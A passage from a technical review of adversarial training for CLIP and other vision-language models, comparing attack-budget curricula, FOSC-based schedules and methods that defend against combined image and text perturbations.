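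Ngnawé and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack only on Swin, for Cars and Aircraft. It lowered the scheduled networks' robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points compared with APGD. Other curricula lost most of their advantage under AutoAttack, but that advantage was only a few points. Even if AutoAttack lowered the CLIP models' robust accuracy five times as much as Swin's, they would keep most of their gain.

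### Expected robustness

The paper also introduces a measure called expected robustness, which averages accuracy over every budget from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon$$

Ngnawé and colleagues estimate expected robustness by testing the network in steps of 1/255 and joining the results with straight lines. If a network had accuracies of 80%, 74%, 66%, 56% and 44% at budgets from 0/255 to 4/255, its expected robustness would be 64.5%. Two networks with the same clean and robust accuracy can differ on this measure, because one may stay accurate until just below the target budget while the other loses most of its accuracy at 1/255.

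The schedule improved expected robustness in all 30 combinations at both budgets, but this measure gives so much weight to clean images and weak attacks that it can rise even when accuracy at the full budget falls. With the supervised ViT on dog breeds, expected robustness rose from 36.93% to 41.62% while accuracy at the full budget fell from 19.97% to 15.69%. Ngnawé and colleagues defend the measure as realistic because in practice some inputs are clean and others are not. That is a fair argument for a system that is rarely attacked. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 4/255 has no reason to pick a smaller budget at random, so robust accuracy at the full budget is the better guide to security.

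### Order or average strength?

A schedule that starts at zero uses weaker attacks on average, which might be enough to explain the improvement. One of the paper's additional experiments makes it possible to check. It drew a new budget at random for each epoch, anywhere between zero and the target. The average is then half the target, and the two-hinge schedule also averages half the target over its 50 epochs. These are the results for the CLIP ConvNeXt at 4/255:

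| Training budget | Cars, clean | Cars, robust | Caltech256, clean | Caltech256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.80% | 1.60% | 61.76% | 42.13% |
| Random in each epoch | 8.10% | 3.90% | 72.25% | 47.07% |
| Two-hinge schedule | 90.90% | 74.10% | 81.19% | 52.68% |

Weaker attacks account for about half the robustness gain on Caltech256, but for almost none of it on Cars, where the network worked only when training moved from weak to strong attacks. Cai and colleagues claimed a similar effect in 2018, but their experiments could not separate it from the effect of rounding the input. This comparison is much cleaner evidence that the order of attacks can matter.

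Ngnawé and colleagues also varied the two hinges for Swin on Cars at 4/255:

| T₁ | T₂ | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Raising the attack budget gradually matters more than training on clean images first. A network that trained on clean images for 12 epochs and then faced the full budget at once lost nearly everything it had learned and did not recover. Training worked well without a clean period when the budget rose slowly over 30 or 50 epochs. Gupta and colleagues trained a WideResNet from scratch and switched straight from clean images to full-strength PGD, and their network recovered, so the danger of a sudden switch evidently depends on the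 network and the training settings.

Raising the budget from epoch 5 to epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy than the default schedule but 3.6 points less clean accuracy, probably because it left more time for training at full strength. Choosing T₁ and T₂ is therefore partly a choice between clean and robust accuracy, much like choosing β in TRADES. An automatic version starts raising the budget once validation accuracy levels off. On Swin and ConvNeXt, it avoided the failures of fixed-budget training but was somewhat less robust than the default schedule, because its budget reached the target only at the end of training.

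### How good was the fixed-budget baseline?

A baseline that fails to train can make almost any alternative look good, so its settings matter. Ngnawé and colleagues searched for a learning rate and weight decay only for fixed-budget training, then reused them for the schedule. In principle this favours the baseline, but the search was limited to 30 minutes, while a single fine-tuning run took between 15 minutes and an hour. They also compared settings by clean accuracy and used an algorithm that drops weak candidates early. On Cars and Aircraft, fixed-budget training stays near chance for 25 epochs or more, so a short search could hardly separate good settings from bad ones.

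The failed runs were also erratic. Ngnawé and colleagues report Swin's fixed-budget clean accuracy on Cars at 8/255 as 13.2% in one table and 6.5% in another. A longer search might have fixed some of these runs, particularly for CLIP, which had the worst fixed-budget results. Better settings seem less likely to close an 80-point gap on Cars.

CLIP can stay accurate when trained with a fixed perturbation budget. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned it with TeCoA at a constant 4/255 and reached 75.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet. TeCoA's last layer consists of text vectors that already match the images, so the model can classify from the first batch, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues started with a randomly initialised one. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained on more images, about 2.6 million in two epochs of ImageNet compared with roughly 400,000 in 50 epochs of Cars, which has about 8,000 training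 images.

The new layer also limits what the result means for CLIP, because it replaces the text encoder. Nothing in the training keeps the image vectors close to the texts that used to match them, so a user could not add classes by typing in their names, as they can with TeCoA or FARE. The experiment tests CLIP's image encoder as a starting point for a single-modality classifier.

The schedule helps much less when the backbone is already robust. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the comparison with four supervised networks that had already been adversarially trained, and the schedule usually raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. For ConvNeXt on Aircraft at 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.2%, while robust accuracy fell from 62.0% to 49.7%. The 12 epochs of clean images probably weaken the robustness these networks start with.

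On the same dataset, an ordinary ConvNeXt with the schedule had 78.4% clean accuracy, almost the same as a robust ConvNeXt with a fixed budget, but its robust accuracy was 24 points lower. Someone who can start from a robust ConvNeXt would usually do better to use it and skip the schedule. The CLIP ConvNeXt is a partial exception. With the schedule, it beat the robust ConvNeXt on Cars in both clean accuracy (90.9% against 86.1%) and robust accuracy (74.1% against 68.4%), but it was far less robust on Caltech256.

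### A FOSC curriculum with few training images

Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, applied a curriculum to CLIP while keeping its text encoder. The method trains on only four images per class, or 148 images for the 37 cat and dog breeds in Oxford Pets. Changing all of CLIP's weights on so little data would risk overfitting and take a lot of memory, so Umrajkar used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W is one of CLIP's weight matrices and x its input, LoRA computes

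$$h = Wx + \gamma BAx$$

W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B, two long, thin matrices. For example, if W has 768 rows and 768 columns, A has 4 rows and B has 4 columns, then A and B together contain 6,144 numbers, about 1% of the 589,824 in W. Their product is the same size as W, but it can change the output in only four independent directions.

The curriculum is the one from Dynamic Adversarial Training, in which PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, and the threshold falls steadily to zero. Umrajkar started the threshold at 0.1, where the original method had used 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The training loss is

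$$L(h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), y) + \beta L_{\mathrm{sim}}\left(h(x),\, h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\right)$$

where L is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and L_sim penalises a low cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and attacked images. Umrajkar set β to 1 and describes the loss as inspired by TRADES. One difference is that TRADES compares the label with the prediction for the clean image, while this loss compares it with the prediction for the attacked one.

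The baselines were LoRA on clean images and LoRA with a PGD attack of fixed strength. These are the results for a ViT-B/16 encoder:

| Training | Caltech101, clean | Caltech101, robust | Oxford Pets, clean | Oxford Pets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, clean images | 95.16% | 29.19% | 80.99% | 10.08% |
| LoRA, fixed PGD | 82.60% | 61.01% | 4.80% | 3.24% |
| DAC-LoRA | 94.20% | 72.86% | 81.98% | 44.45% |

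Umrajkar concludes that the curriculum is crucial for stable training and presents the work as a proof of concept. The table can't support the claim about stability. The fixed-attack baseline failed to train on Oxford Pets, where its clean accuracy of 4.80% on 37 breeds is close to guessing, and on UCF101, a set of human actions, where it scored 1.14%. Umrajkar does not give the perturbation budget used to train the baseline. The DAC-LoRA model in this comparison was trained at 2/255, and if the baseline used 8/255, the lack of a curriculum would be only one of several reasons it failed.

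DAC-LoRA also adds the similarity loss, and no run separates its effect from that of the curriculum. Separating them would require one run with a fixed attack and the similarity loss, and another with the curriculum but without the loss. The loss could easily stabilise training by itself, since it keeps the vectors of clean and attacked images close together. TRADES and FARE use comparable losses, and both have produced usable networks at a constant budget (4/255 for FARE).

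The clean results on Oxford Pets are also low. LoRA on clean images scored 80.99%, below the 87.4% that Fu and Zhang measured for CLIP without fine-tuning. They may have used a different encoder, but fine-tuning on the right classes should not make the model worse. Perhaps 500 training iterations on 148 images were too many.

### A weak test attack

Umrajkar describes the main comparison's test as 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, but another table in the paper lists identical robust accuracies under 2/255. At 8/255, that table gives lower accuracies of 65.27% on Caltech101 and 27.45% on Oxford Pets.

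On either reading, the attack looks weak, because the model trained only on clean images kept 29.19% accuracy on Caltech101, and 41.19% with the ViT-B/32 encoder. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported 0% for an undefended CLIP on both Caltech101 and Oxford Pets at 4/255, using two of AutoAttack's attacks. Plain PGD is normally enough. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), ten steps at the same budget left CLIP with 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and 0.04% on STL-10. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also found no robustness in the original CLIP at 2/255. These models had no LoRA training, but there is no obvious reason why LoRA training on a few clean images would make CLIP resist attacks.

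DAC-LoRA's scores are also surprisingly high. Its 65.27% on Caltech101 at 8/255 is slightly above the 64.0% that Wang, Xie and colleagues measured at 4/255 for a larger encoder trained with FARE. DAC-LoRA had the advantage of training on the dataset's own classes, but it used only about 400 images. A stronger attack would probably lower its scores a lot, and might change the size of its lead over fixed PGD on Caltech101, where the baseline did learn something.

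### What a FOSC threshold means for CLIP

More generally, a starting threshold of 0.1 is a problem because FOSC depends on the scale of the loss. If g is the gradient of the loss at the current image and δ is the current perturbation, FOSC is ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩. Both terms scale with g, so multiplying the loss by ten multiplies FOSC by ten, even though the attack and the network's decisions stay the same.

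For CLIP, the temperature changes the size of the gradient. Suppose there are only two texts, and d is the image's similarity to the correct text minus its similarity to the wrong one. If m is the multiplier 1/τ, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−md)). Before the attack begins, δ is zero and FOSC is

$$c(x) = \frac{m}{1+e^{md}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x d\|_1$$

The factor ε‖∇d‖₁ estimates how far an attack could lower d, and it doesn't depend on the temperature. Suppose it equals 0.3 for two images, one with d = 0.02 and the other with d = 0.20. By this estimate, an attack could change the prediction for both. Their FOSC values before the attack would be:

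| Similarity gap d | m = 1 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 3.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00000006 |

With a multiplier of 1, both images start slightly above the threshold of 0.1. With CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, the uncertain image starts far above it, while the confident one starts so far below it that PGD would stop at its first check and leave the image almost unchanged. FOSC would indicate a nearly perfect attack because the loss has become flat, although the image is still vulnerable. PGD would keep stopping early on this image until the very end of the curriculum.

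Something like this could have happened in DAC-LoRA. Repeated training on a few images per class tends to make a model very confident on them, and attacks on those images would then stop early. The weaker attacks would make fine-tuning more stable, but this would have little to do with a planned progression from easy to hard. Umrajkar's plots show the average number of attack steps rising during training, which a falling threshold would produce at almost any scale. They don't show how many confidently classified images the attack barely changed.

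The scale of FOSC also depends on the budget. Before an attack, FOSC at 2/255 is a quarter of its value at 8/255, so the same threshold of 0.1 permits a much less complete attack at the smaller budget. A threshold tuned for CIFAR-10 classifiers therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed degree of attack completeness on CLIP, and neither does one tuned for CLIP at another temperature.

Dividing FOSC by ε‖g‖₁ would remove most of the problem. The result is 1 for an unmodified image and 0 once every pixel has moved as far as possible in the direction that raises the loss. The multiplier cancels out completely with two texts. With more, it still affects each wrong text's share of the gradient, but no longer the overall scale. An attack on the confident image would then continue as long as the computer could represent its tiny gradient.

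### Could a schedule help zero-shot fine-tuning?

Strong attacks can damage CLIP early in fine-tuning even when there is no new classifier layer. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP with the FARE loss at several fixed budgets. At 8/255 and 10/255, clean accuracy dropped sharply and training was unstable early on. FARE has no randomly initialised last layer, so such a layer can't be the only cause of early damage.

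Epsilon-Scheduling would need some changes to help here. Its clean period is meant to let the network learn a new task, but FARE's task is to reproduce the original CLIP's vectors, which an exact copy of CLIP already does. At a budget of zero, the loss would be zero and the weights would not change. With TeCoA, a clean period would be ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet's class names, which may itself reduce accuracy on other classes. The gradual rise in the budget could still help both methods, and the Swin results suggest that it matters more than the clean period.

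Khodabandeh and colleagues chose to limit how far the encoder may move on clean images. Their method, LORE, minimises the FARE loss subject to

$$\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

where φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ_θ the one in training. A small additional network sets a penalty weight for each image and raises it when the clean vector moves beyond the limit. With ρ = 0.1, LORE kept clean accuracy high and stable even at 10/255. It also gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than adding the same penalty to FARE with a constant weight.

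LORE and Epsilon-Scheduling both try to keep clean performance high while robustness develops. LORE enforces this throughout training, and could in principle be combined with a rising budget. The evidence for LORE comes from its measured accuracy, because its theoretical guarantee is weak. Khodabandeh and colleagues proved that no image-text similarity can change by more than 2√ρ, which is 0.63 for ρ = 0.1. An image's CLIP similarities to "dog" and "wolf" may differ by only 0.02, so the guarantee would still allow the prediction to change.

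Wang, Xie and colleagues also moved from weak to strong attacks when they trained ΔCLIP adversarially on web images and captions, without starting from CLIP's image encoder. They trained in stages for efficiency, using two steps of PGD in the first stage, three in the second and four in the third. The budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255 only in the last stage, which used about 2% of the training samples. ΔCLIP kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 and 88.0% on Cars, compared with 35.4% and 12.7% for a FARE encoder. This comparison can't show how much the order of attacks contributed, because ΔCLIP is larger, it was trained on far more adversarial data, and the image resolution rose along with the strength of the attack.

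## What changes when both the image and the text can be attacked?

In all the CLIP experiments so far, the attacker could change only the pixels. That assumption is fair for zero-shot classification, where the user normally writes the class names, but weaker for image search. A seller who uploads a product photograph usually writes its description too, and could alter both to rank higher.

A second input gives the inner maximisation two things to search over. If x is an image, t its text and d(t, t′) the number of edits that turn t into t′, the objective becomes

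$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\;\; d(t,t') \le k} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, t')\right]$$

The attacker now has two budgets, ε for pixel changes and k for text edits, and a curriculum has to specify how each one increases. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same notation for both budgets, defining the text budget as a limit on the size of something added to the text. This hides the main difficulty, which is that words are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The survey also observes that current defences mostly address attacks on a single kind of input.

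### Text has no small steps

PGD changes an input in small steps, which works for pixel values but not for text, since there is nothing between "dog" and "dig". The text encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector, but a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that belongs to no token. PGD therefore cannot produce an altered sentence. FOSC also fails on text, because it estimates how much the loss could still rise if the input kept moving in a straight line, which text cannot do.

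The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. A sentence of 50 characters has 101 places for an edit: the 50 characters and the 51 gaps before, between and after them. With an alphabet of 60 symbols, that allows about 6,000 insertions and replacements, and roughly 37 million ways to make two in a row. With one edit allowed (k = 1), a computer could try every edit and find the exact inner maximum, which is infeasible for a photograph, but repeating this for every sentence in every training step would be too slow.

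Editing text can also change its meaning. A perturbation of 8/255 nearly always leaves a picture of a dog looking like a dog, but changing one letter turns "dog" into "hog". Adversarial training then teaches the model that the two words mean the same thing. The problem is worse when attacks replace whole words. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) cite a study of one such attack that changed the meaning of 56.5% of the sentences it altered, and they chose character edits for this reason.

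### Why pairs in a batch depend on one another

CLIP's contrastive loss adds a difficulty that has nothing to do with text being discrete. Take a batch of two pairs, a dog photograph with "A dog on a beach." and a wolf photograph with "A wolf in the snow." Suppose each photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with its own text and 0.20 with the other. With the usual multiplier of 100, the contrastive loss is about 0.0003. Now suppose the attacker has found two ways to alter each photograph (all the numbers are invented):

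| Altered photograph | Similarity to dog text | Similarity to wolf text |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, version A | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dog, version B | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Wolf, version C | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Wolf, version D | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Versions A and B both leave the dog photograph 0.02 closer to its own text than to the wolf text. If the loss only asked which text fits the dog photograph, they would be equally damaging. But it also asks which photograph fits each text, and the answer depends on the wolf photograph. These are the losses for the whole batch:

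| | Wolf, version C | Wolf, version D |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, version A | 0.050 | 0.362 |
| Dog, version B | 0.207 | 0.067 |

If the attacker uses D for the wolf, version A is the worse perturbation of the dog photograph, because D is then closer to the dog text than version A is. If the attacker uses C, version B is worse. The same thing happens when the attacker edits the texts instead.

Two shortcuts fail in this example. An attack that starts from B and C and changes one photograph at a time stops there, short of the maximum of 0.362, because either change lowers the loss. An attack that only lowers each photograph's similarity to its own text chooses A and C, which has the lowest loss of the four combinations.

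TeCoA and FARE avoid this because they compare each image with targets that don't depend on the rest of the batch. In AdvFLYP, each pair's loss does depend on the other pairs, but PGD can use gradients to perturb all the images jointly. A search over words has no gradient, so it can't do the same for captions.

### VILLA: perturbing vectors instead of words

The earliest large attempt at adversarial training with both inputs sidestepped the discreteness of text. VILLA, which Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, perturbs the vectors that represent words and the features that an object detector extracts from regions of the image. Both are continuous, so PGD works on them. If v stands for the image features and w for the word vectors, the loss is

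$$L(v,w) + \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(v+\delta,\,w) + \max_{\|\eta\| \le \varepsilon} L(v,\,w+\eta) + \alpha R_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here L is the ordinary loss on the label, the norm measures the overall length of a perturbation, and R_KL is a stability term like the one in TRADES. Each maximum is taken over perturbations of one input while the other stays clean, so the image and text are never attacked together.

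Gan and colleagues mainly wanted to improve accuracy on clean inputs, more than robustness. They applied VILLA to UNITER, a model that processes image regions and words together. The larger UNITER improved from 74.02 to 74.87 on a test of questions about pictures and from 62.8 to 65.7 on a harder test of commonsense reasoning. The smaller version's average over six tasks rose from 78.06 to 79.21. These gains seem odd at first because adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean inputs.

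The perturbations probably helped by reducing overfitting. Fine-tuning another model, LXMERT, with VILLA lowered its accuracy on training data and raised it on validation data. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar benefit in image classifiers trained on few images. Which input VILLA perturbed made little difference. On the question-answering test, the smaller UNITER scored 72.70 without VILLA, 73.50 with perturbed text, 73.50 with perturbed images and 73.59 with both.

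None of this is much evidence about security, because an attacker typing words cannot enter a vector that lies between two of them, and the features of image regions are several steps removed from the pixels.

### LEAF: searching for damaging typos

LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, deals with real edits. It applies the idea of FARE to the text encoder. If ψ₀ is CLIP's original text encoder and ψ_θ the one in training, the objective is

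$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{d(t_i,t'_i)\le k} \left\|\psi_\theta(t'_i) - \psi_0(t_i)\right\|_2^2$$

The encoder must learn to give each misspelt sentence the vector that the original encoder gave the correctly spelt version. Each sentence's loss involves no other sentence or image, so it no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

LEAF searches for a bad typo in two stages. It first tries a space in 50 random places in the sentence and keeps the place where the loss is highest. It then tries 50 random characters in that place and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. This takes 100 trials, while a full search of a 50-character sentence would take about 6,000. A processor can also run each set of 50 trials for a whole batch at once. For two edits, LEAF repeats the procedure.

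The shortcut loses little accuracy under attack. In a test on CLIP's ViT-B/32, LEAF took 3.2 seconds to attack 128 sentences, while Charmer, a thorough search, took 118 seconds. After one epoch of training, accuracy under a one-character attack was 59.8% with LEAF and 60.2% with Charmer.

To keep the text encoder from learning to treat different words as the same, LEAF accepts an edit only if it leaves the sentence with fewer English words than before, so "cat" can become "cqt" but not "car". Without this rule, training improved resistance to typos but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet to 65.5%, from 74.7% before the text encoder was fine-tuned. The encoder may have learned to give "cat" and "car" similar vectors, which would lower accuracy because the model classifies an image by comparing it with the vectors of the class names.

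Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured robustness to text attacks by reversing zero-shot classification, using pictures as the labels for text. They took news items on four topics from AG-News and chose one picture for each topic. The predicted topic was the one whose picture had the vector closest to that of the news item. The table shows ViT-L/14 with each combination of encoders. The image attack uses two of AutoAttack's attacks with a budget of 2/255. The text attack uses Charmer to change one character.

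| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, image attack | AG-News, clean | AG-News, text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| FARE | Original | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Original | LEAF | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

With FARE's image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy under the text attack from 44.5% to 63.2% (63.3% in the paper's introduction). It lowered accuracy by about two points on clean ImageNet images and by 1.6 points under the image attack. A robust encoder for one input did not protect against attacks on the other. Accuracy under the text attack rose by similar amounts for two larger models, from 37.5% to 53.3% and from 32.9% to 46.3%.

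A single typo is also a much weaker attack than a pixel perturbation. The original CLIP kept 44.7% accuracy under the worst typo that Charmer found, but 0% under a pixel perturbation of 2/255. About four edits brought its text accuracy close to zero.

Training with one random typo per sentence improved accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, just over half of the 18.7 points gained with the full search. Random noise had barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, but a random typo has a reasonable chance of being damaging when there are only a few thousand to choose from.

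All four accuracy columns involve an attack on one input at most. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and acknowledge that they did not study an attack that optimises both perturbations together. FARE's theorem allows a rough estimate of the danger. Its bound holds for any pair of vectors, so applying it to the image and then to the text gives

$$\left|\Delta\cos\right| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|\Delta\phi\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2} + \frac{2\,\|\Delta\psi\|_2}{\|\psi_0(t)\|_2}$$

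where Δφ and Δψ are the shifts in the two vectors. In the earlier example with "dog" and "wolf", the limit on the image's shift was only just tight enough to keep "dog" ahead. If a typo in "dog" can lower that similarity by another 0.01, the guarantee is gone. Two perturbations that are each too small to change the answer may change it together, although the bound also says that the damage to a similarity cannot exceed the sum of the two limits.

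### Training on both kinds of attack

MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training) trains both of CLIP's encoders at once. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, combine a loss that matches attacked images with clean texts and another that matches attacked texts with clean images. As in VILLA, training never pairs an attacked image with an attacked text. The text attack is BERT-Attack, in which a language model suggests replacements for the words that matter most. These are the results after fine-tuning and testing on ImageNet, with 100 steps of PGD for the images:

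| Training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.16% | 0.79% | 13.65% | 1.80% |
| TeCoA | 63.29% | 41.47% | 15.84% | 11.96% |
| MMCoA | 67.79% | 46.58% | 41.34% | 30.02% |

TeCoA, which trains only the image encoder, has little resistance to the text attack, and MMCoA more than doubles TeCoA's accuracy under the combined attack. But the first row gives reason to doubt that the combined attack was well optimised, because the original CLIP did slightly better against it than against the image attack alone. An attacker who can change both inputs can always leave the text unchanged, so a well-optimised combined attack cannot be weaker than the image attack.

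Zhou and colleagues note that the text attack mostly replaces the class name. If it changes "dog" to "wolf" in the list of classes, a model that no longer gives that label to dogs has hardly made a mistake. Some of MMCoA's gain may come from learning which replacements this attack tends to make.

*Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* (Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen, 2024) introduces multimodal adversarial training (MAT), which trains on image-text pairs with both parts altered. MAT first changes one token of the text to lower its similarity to the clean image, then takes two PGD steps at 2/255 to lower the image's similarity to the altered text. The weight update uses the normal contrastive loss on the altered pairs.

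MAT's attack thus lowers each pair's similarity without using the rest of the batch, which is the shortcut that led to A and C in the example. Waseda and colleagues used it to save time, since one training iteration took 8.8 seconds, compared with 461 seconds when both attacks maximised the full contrastive loss. They don't report accuracy for the slower version, so it is unknown how much robustness the shortcut loses.

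They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, and tested how often the model ranked a correct caption first for each photograph. The joint attack, SGA, uses several images and texts to perturb each image-text pair, and it had the same two budgets as in training.

| Training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 0.6% |
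| FARE | 75.9% | 69.7% | 53.2% | 27.1% |
| TeCoA, adapted to retrieval | 83.1% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 27.5% |
| MAT | 83.7% | 77.4% | 72.2% | 37.5% |

MAT beats the adapted TeCoA by ten points under the joint attack and loses nothing on clean data. More worryingly, every model does badly in the last column. MAT loses 6.3 points under the image attack, 11.5 under the text attack and 46.2 under the joint attack. Some of the larger drop is because SGA is a more sophisticated attack than the two separate ones, but the table doesn't show how much. Still, a model that passes tests on each input separately can evidently fail when both change.

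Several changes to the attack used in training made surprisingly little difference. Perturbing the image before the text gave 36.3% under the joint attack, and adding a third round of perturbation gave at most 38.1%. Replacing BERT-Attack with random word edits gave 35.5% in less than half the time, which is consistent with LEAF's result with random typos.

Better data helped as much as attacking the text did. Flickr30k has five captions for each photograph, but the main experiments used only the first. In the main comparison, adding the other four raised accuracy under the joint attack from 36.4% to 45.6%. Captions generated by a language model given the photograph raised it to 40.3%. A caption mentions only some of what a photograph shows, so several captions presumably give the encoder a more complete target. The full gain depends on having several human-written captions per image, which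 web data rarely provides.

MAT also worked on ALBEF and BLIP, two other models that relate images to text, but it has an advantage only when there is text to attack. When the attacker could change only the image, BLIP's captions scored lower on CIDEr with MAT (74.4) than with FARE (77.8).

AGH-MAT instead focuses on the model's attention. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models*, observed that attacks shift attention between image and text and distort it within each. Their method keeps the attention maps for attacked inputs close to those for clean inputs, and uses the original model to limit how far the new one drifts. It also combines attention from shallow and deep layers. In the abstract, they claim superior performance on 15 datasets but give no figures, and MAT's published comparisons don't include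 AGH-MAT.

### Which curricula are possible?

A curriculum needs something to raise, and the choice depends on how the attacker changes the text. For perturbed word vectors, as in VILLA, every idea from image classifiers carries over, including FOSC. If the perturbation δ may have any length up to ε and g is the gradient, the largest remaining increase in the loss is

$$c = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 - \langle \delta, g\rangle$$

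This is the earlier formula with the Euclidean length of g in place of the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With ε = 0.1, g = (4, 3) and δ = (0.06, 0.08), it gives 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02, so the attack has nearly converged.

When PGD perturbs pixels and word vectors together, the total FOSC is the sum of the image and text values. A single threshold on the sum would be a mistake, because a large image gradient could hide a text attack that has barely begun. The schedule could avoid this by dividing each value by its own ε and gradient norm, as suggested earlier for CLIP's temperature, and giving each its own threshold. In a contrastive batch, FOSC for one image also changes whenever the attack moves another image or text, so the schedule would have to check the batch as a whole.

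However, such a curriculum would prepare the model for an attack that doesn't occur in practice. A typo can split one token into three, but perturbing the original word vectors can't increase their number. The radius in embedding space therefore has no fixed relation to the number of typos.

For real edits, the budget itself can only be a count. LEAF's target is one character, which leaves room for no more than a switch from zero to one. A smoother schedule would have to vary something else:

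| What rises during training | Pixels or word vectors | Real text edits |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | ε, in steps of any size | k, in whole numbers |
| Effort of the search | PGD steps | edits tried per sentence |
| Share of inputs attacked | any share of the batch | any share of the batch |
| Completeness of the attack | FOSC | gap to the best edit in a full search |

Raising the number of edits LEAF tries from 1 to 50 would move it from random typos to its full attack. The full search in the last row takes more computation, but at k = 1 it finds the true maximum, whereas a FOSC of zero may indicate only a local one. For a 50-character sentence, a full search needs about 60 times as many trials as LEAF, so it would be practical on a small sample, to check how strong the training attack is. Friendly Adversarial Training's rule of stopping an attack soon after the prediction changes also works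 for edits because it needs no gradient.

Training against both attacks also requires choosing which budget to raise first. The retrieval results suggest caution with the image budget. Before any adversarial training, an image attack at 2/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy from 92.1% to 11.9%, while changing one token lowered it only to 75.4%. A sensible first attempt would include text edits from the start and raise the pixel budget gradually. Adding the text attack only at the end would risk the forgetting that Cai and colleagues saw when each stage of the curriculum replaced the previous one.

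Neither LEAF nor MAT tests such a schedule. LEAF fixed k at one, or at two in a comparison, and MAT kept both its budgets constant. MMCoA and AGH-MAT are not presented as curricula either, so the question appears to be open. VILLA comes closest, since it pre-trained the smaller UNITER for 100,000 ordinary steps followed by 100,000 adversarial ones. To save time, Gan and colleagues used 425,000 ordinary and 75,000 adversarial steps for the larger model. They measured clean performance and did not compare this order with adversarial training from the start.

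A joint curriculum, if it helps, may mainly improve clean accuracy. When Waseda and colleagues increased MAT's image attack from two PGD steps to ten, accuracy under the joint attack rose by only one point, from 37.5% to 38.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.9%. Starting with two steps and ending with ten might avoid some of that 3.8-point loss. A fair test would include a run that draws the number of steps at random, as Ngnawé and colleagues did with the pixel budget, because otherwise any gain could come from the attacks being weaker on average.

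## Does adversarial training carry over to models that answer in text?

Adversarial training can make large vision-language models (LVLMs) much more robust, but the results depend on which part of the model it changes and how much computation it uses. The approach that needs the least computation, which Schlarmann and colleagues used in FARE, trains only CLIP's image encoder and then places it in the LVLM. Other methods train the whole model end to end, or train the encoder on the model's preference between two answers. Defences against harmful requests, by contrast, may leave the image encoder unchanged.

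### What should the attack maximise?

An LVLM gives PGD no single label to attack, because its answer is a series of tokens and each one depends on those before it. For an image x, a question q and an answer y of T tokens, the usual loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\left(y_t \mid x,\, q,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. The gradient runs back through the language model, the projector and the image encoder to the pixels, so PGD still works. However, a higher loss no longer means a more serious mistake.

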